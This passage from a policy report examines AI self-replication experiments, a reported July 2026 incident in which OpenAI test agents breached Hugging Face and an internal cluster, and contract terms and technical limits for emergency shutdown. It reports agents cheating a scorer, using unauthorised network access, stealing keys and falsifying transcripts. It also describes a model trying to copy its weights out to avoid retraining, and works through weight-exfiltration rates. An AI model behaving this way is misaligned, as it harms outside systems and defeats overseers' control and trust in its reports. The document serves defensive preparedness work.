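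In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported some of the first cases of AI models replicating themselves. When told to do so, a model from Meta started a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. The researchers supplied the agent software and let each model use the computer that held its own weights, so neither had to break into anything or find a new host. In a 2025 study by the same group, a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials, again with direct access to the target. These experiments showed that models anyone could download were able to start copies of themselves, but didn't test whether the models could escape.

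#### Whether models try to copy themselves

In most of these tests, the researchers told the model to make a copy. A few experiments instead gave models a reason to do so without being told. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing its developer's plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another experiment, more than half the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under pressure at work and had control of a group of servers. The UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

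The results suggest that current models rarely try to copy themselves in ordinary use but may do so in particular situations. A provider can't rely on a low average rate, because a model that has started attacking hospitals is already in an unusual situation. A criminal could also tell a model to copy itself, as Palisade did.

Developers' rules now give less weight to autonomous replication than they used to. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release. Both companies made these changes while the measured ability was rising quickly, though they may have had good reasons.

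### Whether any weights left OpenAI in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents escaping from a developer's control. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat.

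For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' attack on Hugging Face. They found that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared software store over about five days. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Because they were trying to get a better score, they had little use for a copy of their model on another computer.

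#### How long OpenAI took to respond

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed some of them exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual activity. The staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. The agents overloaded the software store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents were back on the internet.

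Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI's next important alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents got back online. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys.

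If the agents had been copying a one-terabyte model, they could have sent it nine times in eleven and a half days at 10 megabytes per second. At 10 gigabits per second, they could have sent it 25 times in the five and a half hours after the alert. The delay in detection was much longer than the delay in acting, but the decision in June not to stop the test probably had worse consequences than either delay.

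#### What the agents took

The public evidence suggests that the weights stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report covers the agents' activity in detail but describes no transfer of weights. The agents did send out a signing key, which let them create administrator accounts for the software store. They also copied data out of Hugging Face, including a private 731-megabyte file. A one-terabyte model is almost 1,400 times as large as that file, so a transfer would have been much easier to notice in OpenAI's network records. The cluster they took over supported the virtual machines where agents carried out their tasks, and OpenAI doesn't mention any weights stored there.

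However, OpenAI doesn't say in the report that it ruled out a transfer. Wijk and colleagues studied the period up to 13 July, so their review didn't cover 19 July, when the agents had the most access to OpenAI's systems. The review also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These were small-scale tests of the method, but they are a reason not to rely on the agents' own records. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings but hasn't said whether these included its finding about a transfer.

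The commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy got out, even though it says a copy isn't "all that likely". This request is reasonable, and OpenAI could largely meet it by publishing the total amount of data that left the affected networks for unapproved destinations between late May and 19 July. If the total was smaller than the model's weights file, the whole file could not have left through those networks. An independent firm could confirm this without revealing the model's size.

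Stopping the model's use inside OpenAI took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of models and locked their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been handling very little traffic. Finding every version took ten days, even though OpenAI owned the model, controlled its own systems and faced no known resistance at this stage.

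In the July attack, therefore, the agents reached other companies' systems while their model stayed on OpenAI's. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers, and OpenAI could stop them completely by ending the test runs. If an agent had started a copy of the model elsewhere, that copy would have kept running after the test runs ended.

### How hard it is to host a stolen model

The best reason to expect few hidden copies of the largest models is that they are hard to run. The one-terabyte model needs 8 to 16 chips, depending on their memory. Air and colleagues put the price of two 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 16 would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or roughly $29,000 to $47,000 a month. To rent them, an agent would need an account, a means of payment and perhaps a convincing identity. If it took over a company's own servers instead, staff would probably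 notice the unauthorized work on their most expensive machines.

Few servers on the internet have chips that can run a large model, and many of those servers belong to companies with good security. A copy on a hacked server is also lost when the owner wipes the machine, unless it has already moved to another. A single copy would therefore be fairly fragile, but it could do a lot of damage while it lasted because it could serve dozens of agents.

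Smaller models weaken this argument. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and can run on some consumer graphics cards. The 27B model did as well as GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test. A thief or an agent could also compress the large model to 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Compression usually makes a model somewhat less capable, but the loss may not matter to someone attacking a hospital.

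Copies of small models are easier to hide but usually less dangerous, since anyone can already download small models such as Qwen. They become more dangerous as small models improve. If a model that fits on one chip can do next year what the largest models do now, the cost of hosting will hinder only copies of the newest systems.

Stolen accounts weaken the argument about money and identity. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents used exposed login details for four accounts on four outside services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read information from the other two. They also took over a machine that a customer was renting from Modal, another cloud company, and launched part of the attack from it. None of these accounts hosted a copy of the model, but they show that agents can find someone else's account and use it without paying or passing an identity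 check.

A copy on stolen machines would leave signs a careful provider could look for, including a very large file transfer, unusual chip use and new software for running models. Air and colleagues point out that AI companies do these things every day. They also cite a security firm's estimate that businesses typically take ten days to detect an intruder. Each of Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If the agent in the running example used the hospital's stolen cloud account to rent 16 chips, the hospital might first learn about the copy from a $40,000 bill.

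## Preparing an emergency shutdown in advance

In the cases so far, people often spent longer deciding whom to call and whether to act than shutting systems down. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs. A developer and its providers can settle many of these questions before an emergency, without the pressure of ongoing financial losses or the risk of an agent reading their email.

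In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that there is no clear threshold for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". They also recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, track computing resources and protect employees who raise concerns. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone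 notices.

A provider still needs to know how many minutes count as "rapid". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what anyone ordering a shutdown has to find out: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check the result. Companies can't identify the source before an incident happens, but they can prepare most of the other answers.

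### What developers have promised

In their published policies, developers say much more about when to release a model than about how to stop one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic committed to developing internal procedures for incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the details from an earlier Anthropic policy. The company would prepare to pause training, to respond to a security incident involving the weights, and to restrict access to a model in emergencies "that cannot otherwise be mitigated", and it would run exercises. The evaluation gave Anthropic half marks because the company had promised to write procedures but had not described any, and had not mentioned sharing information with outsiders during an incident.

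In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to the published version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. The main components of the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and internal governance. None of these is a shutdown plan, and the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". However, Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, which would help responders.

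OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind promises to inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches one, according to Zhang and colleagues. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, all three companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. That agreement doesn't cover what a provider should do about an agent that is already running. After the July attack, OpenAI set a target of roughly an hour for dealing with its most severe alerts, which is more useful because somebody can test whether the company meets it.

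Lawmakers may write more of these rules, but companies can change their contracts without waiting for them. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered California officials to advance a proposed emergency kill switch and pursue independent safety audits (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) lists two more federal bills from that month, one of which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents.

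### Nine terms for an emergency clause

Standard cloud terms let a provider suspend a customer but do not require it to. An emergency clause would add a limited duty to act.

The parties could define the shutdown trigger with a general phrase such as "loss of control" or with a list of specific events. A general phrase covers unforeseen events, but lawyers can argue about whether it applies while the agent keeps working. A list is quicker to apply if logs or victims can show that an event occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes some usable examples, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or subverting its monitoring (U.S. House of Representatives). The parties could also set the trigger at a level on a graded scale, but that level must not be too high. At level 5 of the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's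 *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work. The best compromise seems to be a list of events that permit serious measures, plus a general phrase that permits only a short, narrow stop.

Each company should always have someone on duty who can order a stop without asking a manager. A rota of trained staff is safer than naming individuals, which makes responsibility clear but leaves gaps when they take holidays. The people on the rota should not be running the work they may have to stop. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue.

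A time limit in minutes is easier to test and enforce than a requirement to act "promptly", though it gives the provider less flexibility. A very short limit for every action would push the provider towards closing the whole account, because that is easiest. Separate limits would let the provider block outgoing traffic within minutes and take longer to find the right machines.

Some of the shutdown could be automatic. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, and a planned series of stronger measures against an AI that deliberately resists. But responders may not know in the first hour which kind of incident they face. They could automate the first narrow step in both cases and leave the broader steps to people.

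**Scope.** The provider should shut down only what it must to end the danger, so it needs to know what runs where. The developer could help by keeping each model, its agents and its logs in separate accounts. The clause also needs to specify when the provider may go from shutting down one account to shutting down all of them. Otherwise, the provider could spend hours on narrow measures that fail.

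After a shutdown, investigators will need the AI system's logs and perhaps its weights as evidence. The developer will want to hold both, but its own systems may be unsafe, and it has an interest in what the investigators find. The provider could keep an encrypted copy while an outside firm holds the key. This is slower than letting the developer keep everything, but neither company could quietly destroy the evidence.

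A shutdown that expires automatically protects the customer if the provider refuses to lift it, but it is dangerous if the agent is only dormant. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies that restart once people relax the restrictions. An independent reviewer, such as a security firm that both companies pay, could decide whether to extend the shutdown.

The provider will hesitate to shut a system down if every mistake means losing its fees, but it has little reason to restore service if its fees are never at risk. The customer could pay as usual for the first day of a shutdown, and the provider could give up its fees after that if the shutdown proves unjustified. For the developer that pays AWS $50 million a month, a day's fees come to about $1.6 million.

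Staff who fear a lawsuit will call a lawyer before shutting anything down. A good-faith clause should cover honest mistakes, but not shutdowns made for commercial reasons or without basic checks. The clause binds only the companies that sign it, so a provider that shares a building with other tenants would also need those tenants to agree to similar protection, or a statute that provides it.

**Warning other hosts.** Confidentiality terms can prevent a provider from telling its competitors about an agent that may be moving to their machines. The developer could pass on the warnings, but that fails if the agent controls the developer's email. A more reliable approach is to let providers warn each other directly but share only information that helps find the agent, such as network addresses and file fingerprints.

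Six companies have already agreed to share risk and safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Zhang and colleagues. They include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not CoreWeave or SpaceX. A 2015 US law lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability, though ArcaMax reported in June that the law's long-term renewal had stalled. Official reporting is too slow to replace direct warnings between companies. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, while a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 allows 72 hours, according to Zhang and colleagues.

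The clauses below are illustrations. Their numbers are placeholders, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

| Term | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "An emergency exists when either party has evidence that an AI system has, without permission, entered a third party's computers, gained access to its own weights or disabled its monitoring." |
| Named people | "Each party keeps two duty officers on call at all times. Either officer may act alone." |
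| Time limit | "The Provider blocks outgoing traffic from the affected machines within 15 minutes of an emergency notice and stops those machines within one hour." |
| Scope | "The Provider stops the smallest group of machines that will end the emergency. If the activity continues for 30 minutes after that, the Provider may stop the whole account." |
| Evidence | "The Provider copies the logs to separate storage, locks the weights and keeps both for 90 days." |
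| Restart | "A stop ends after 24 hours unless the independent reviewer extends it. The reviewer publishes the conditions for restart to both parties." |
| Cost | "The Customer pays its normal fees for the first 24 hours. If the reviewer finds the stop unjustified, the Provider waives later fees." |
| Good faith | "A party that makes reasonable checks and records its reasons is not liable for an honest mistake. This does not protect a party that seeks a commercial advantage." |
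| Warning | "Within 15 minutes of confirming an emergency, each party sends the relevant addresses and file fingerprints to every host on the agreed list, despite any duty of confidentiality." |

### Slowing down the weights

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays in data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Keeping the system's weights from leaving the data centres is therefore worth some effort.

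Sending text answers to users takes very little network capacity. If one copy of the model handles 50 conversations and sends 400 bytes of text a second in each, it sends 20 kilobytes a second. The developer could limit the server to one megabyte a second, 50 times that rate, and copying the one-terabyte file out would still take about eleven and a half days. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this general kind in May 2025. Such limits work less well for models that send users large images or video.

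An agent that controlled 100 servers could send part of the file through each and finish in under three hours, so the developer also needs an alarm on the total sent by all servers. If the alarm sounds once ten gigabytes have gone to an unapproved destination, 100 servers sending at the limit would trigger it in 100 seconds. A single server would take nearly three hours to trigger it, but would have sent only 1% of the file by then. The provider should enforce the limit on its own network equipment, because an agent that had taken over a server could remove a limit set on that server. Two people could approve temporary exceptions when the developer itself has to move the weights.

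Expiring credentials limit the risk from keys that nobody knows about, one of the weaknesses Colgan and colleagues identify. If every key lasts an hour and responders stop renewing them, even an unlisted key fails within the hour. This does not help if the agent controls the system that issues keys, so responders must also be able to replace signing keys quickly, such as the one OpenAI's agents took.

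### Phone numbers and drills

The duty officers should have each other's phone numbers on paper. An agent that can read a company's messages may also be able to imitate its executives, so anyone who receives an order by phone should hang up and call the listed number. On the same call, the officers can compare the provider's power readings with what the developer sees on its screens.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI companies, compute providers and government agencies hold regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that developers share their scenarios of how things could go wrong with governments for use in these exercises. RAND runs a series of exercises that simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's top officials during an AI crisis.

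These exercises let people practise making decisions, but the companies need a live drill to test whether a technician at the second cloud company can find the right machines at three in the morning. The developer could run a harmless program that behaves like the agent, give one provider a single network address, and time how long the provider takes to stop the program and every copy of the model in one region. At least one drill a year should be unannounced.

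### Plans for users who depend on the model

Widespread cloud adoption leaves many organisations relying on the same technology, which DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) calls "compounded dependence". A hospital might use the developer's model to summarise patient records and keep a second company's model as a backup, without realising that both run on AWS. The hospital should choose a backup on a different cloud and practise doing the work by hand.

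Users have reasons to prepare even if nobody ever uses an emergency clause. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Preparation could also make a shutdown faster. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the resulting harm will be manageable.

The developer could keep a small reserve running for hospitals and emergency services, using an older model with its own account and keys. Twenty copies would need 160 chips, or 4% of the 4,000 the developer rents from one provider, and could handle 1,000 conversations at once. An agent with a hospital's stolen key might get into the reserve, so the older model should only answer questions and have no access to tools or other systems. The agent's own program could still act on the answers, so the developer would have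 to watch the reserve closely and be willing to shut it down too.

### What could go wrong with the clauses

False alarms will happen. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* notes that a major incident is hard to tell from an ordinary one in its early stages. If the developer loses $10 million in sales for each day its whole service is down, mistakenly shutting it down for an hour costs about $420,000, while mistakenly stopping one agent costs almost nothing.

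Requiring independent confirmation reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose victims' reports and the provider's traffic records each raise a false alarm on 1% of days, and their errors are unrelated. Acting on either would cause about seven mistaken shutdowns a year, while waiting for both would cause one in about 27 years. But if each source catches 80% of real attacks, waiting for both would catch only 64%. One source should therefore be enough for a narrow stop, but a provider should normally need two before it closes the whole account. If the model's weights are already being copied out, the provider should block the transfer first and seek confirmation afterwards.

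A rival could misuse even a careful clause, let alone one as vague as Musk's condition for reclaiming the compute. A list of specific triggers, a 24-hour limit and an outside reviewer would make misuse harder, although a day offline during a product launch could still do a lot of damage. The developer could ask for a heavy penalty if the reviewer found that the rival had acted in bad faith. It could also refuse to let a direct competitor close its whole account based on one source of evidence.

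Governments are harder to restrain by contract. An official could press a provider to declare an emergency that did not exist, or to keep a dangerous system running because a government agency used it. The provider and customer could agree that an official's request does not by itself trigger a shutdown, and that the provider must tell the customer about any such request unless the law forbids it. A lawful order would override this agreement. Still, publishing the list of triggers would make it easier for the provider to refuse an informal request and for outsiders to see when a shutdown did not fit the list.

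The objection about hospitals is the most serious, because a sudden shutdown could hurt patients who have nothing to do with the attack. A partial shutdown and a reserve service address most of this objection, but some users will have no backup, whatever their contracts require. Responders may have to weigh the patients who depend on those users against patients in hospitals the agent has already entered. They will do this better if the developer has listed its critical users in advance.

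### The running example with and without preparation

Suppose again that the hospital detects the attack and calls at nine on Monday morning. Every time in this table is an assumption.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital reaches someone at the first provider who can act | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| The provider traces the attack to the developer's account | 1 hour | 20 minutes |
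| The provider and developer decide what to stop | 3 hours | 10 minutes |
| The provider blocks outgoing traffic | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The other two providers receive a warning and do the same | 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| All three stop the agent's programs and its access to the model | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| The hospital and providers confirm the stop | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **15 hours 30 minutes** | **3 hours** |

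The companies finish at noon if they have prepared and at 12:30 the next morning if they haven't. The slower times are plausible, given how many hours OpenAI and Anthropic each needed to act on their own models. The faster times are targets to aim for in a drill.

If the agent is copying the weights, what matters most is the time until the first provider blocks outgoing traffic, which is six and a half hours without preparation and 45 minutes with it. At one gigabit per second, the agent could send nearly three complete copies in six and a half hours, but only a third of a copy in 45 minutes. At ten gigabits per second, it would finish a copy in 13 minutes, before the traffic was blocked even at the prepared companies. With the limit of one megabyte per second, a single server could send less than 0.3% of the file in 45 minutes.

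These figures assume that the agent starts copying when the hospital calls. OpenAI's agents were back online for eleven and a half days before the alert of 19 July, and in that time even one server sending at the limit could have sent almost the whole terabyte. The developer in the example would need the ten-gigabyte alarm to catch the transfer on the first day, long before the hospital had any reason to call.
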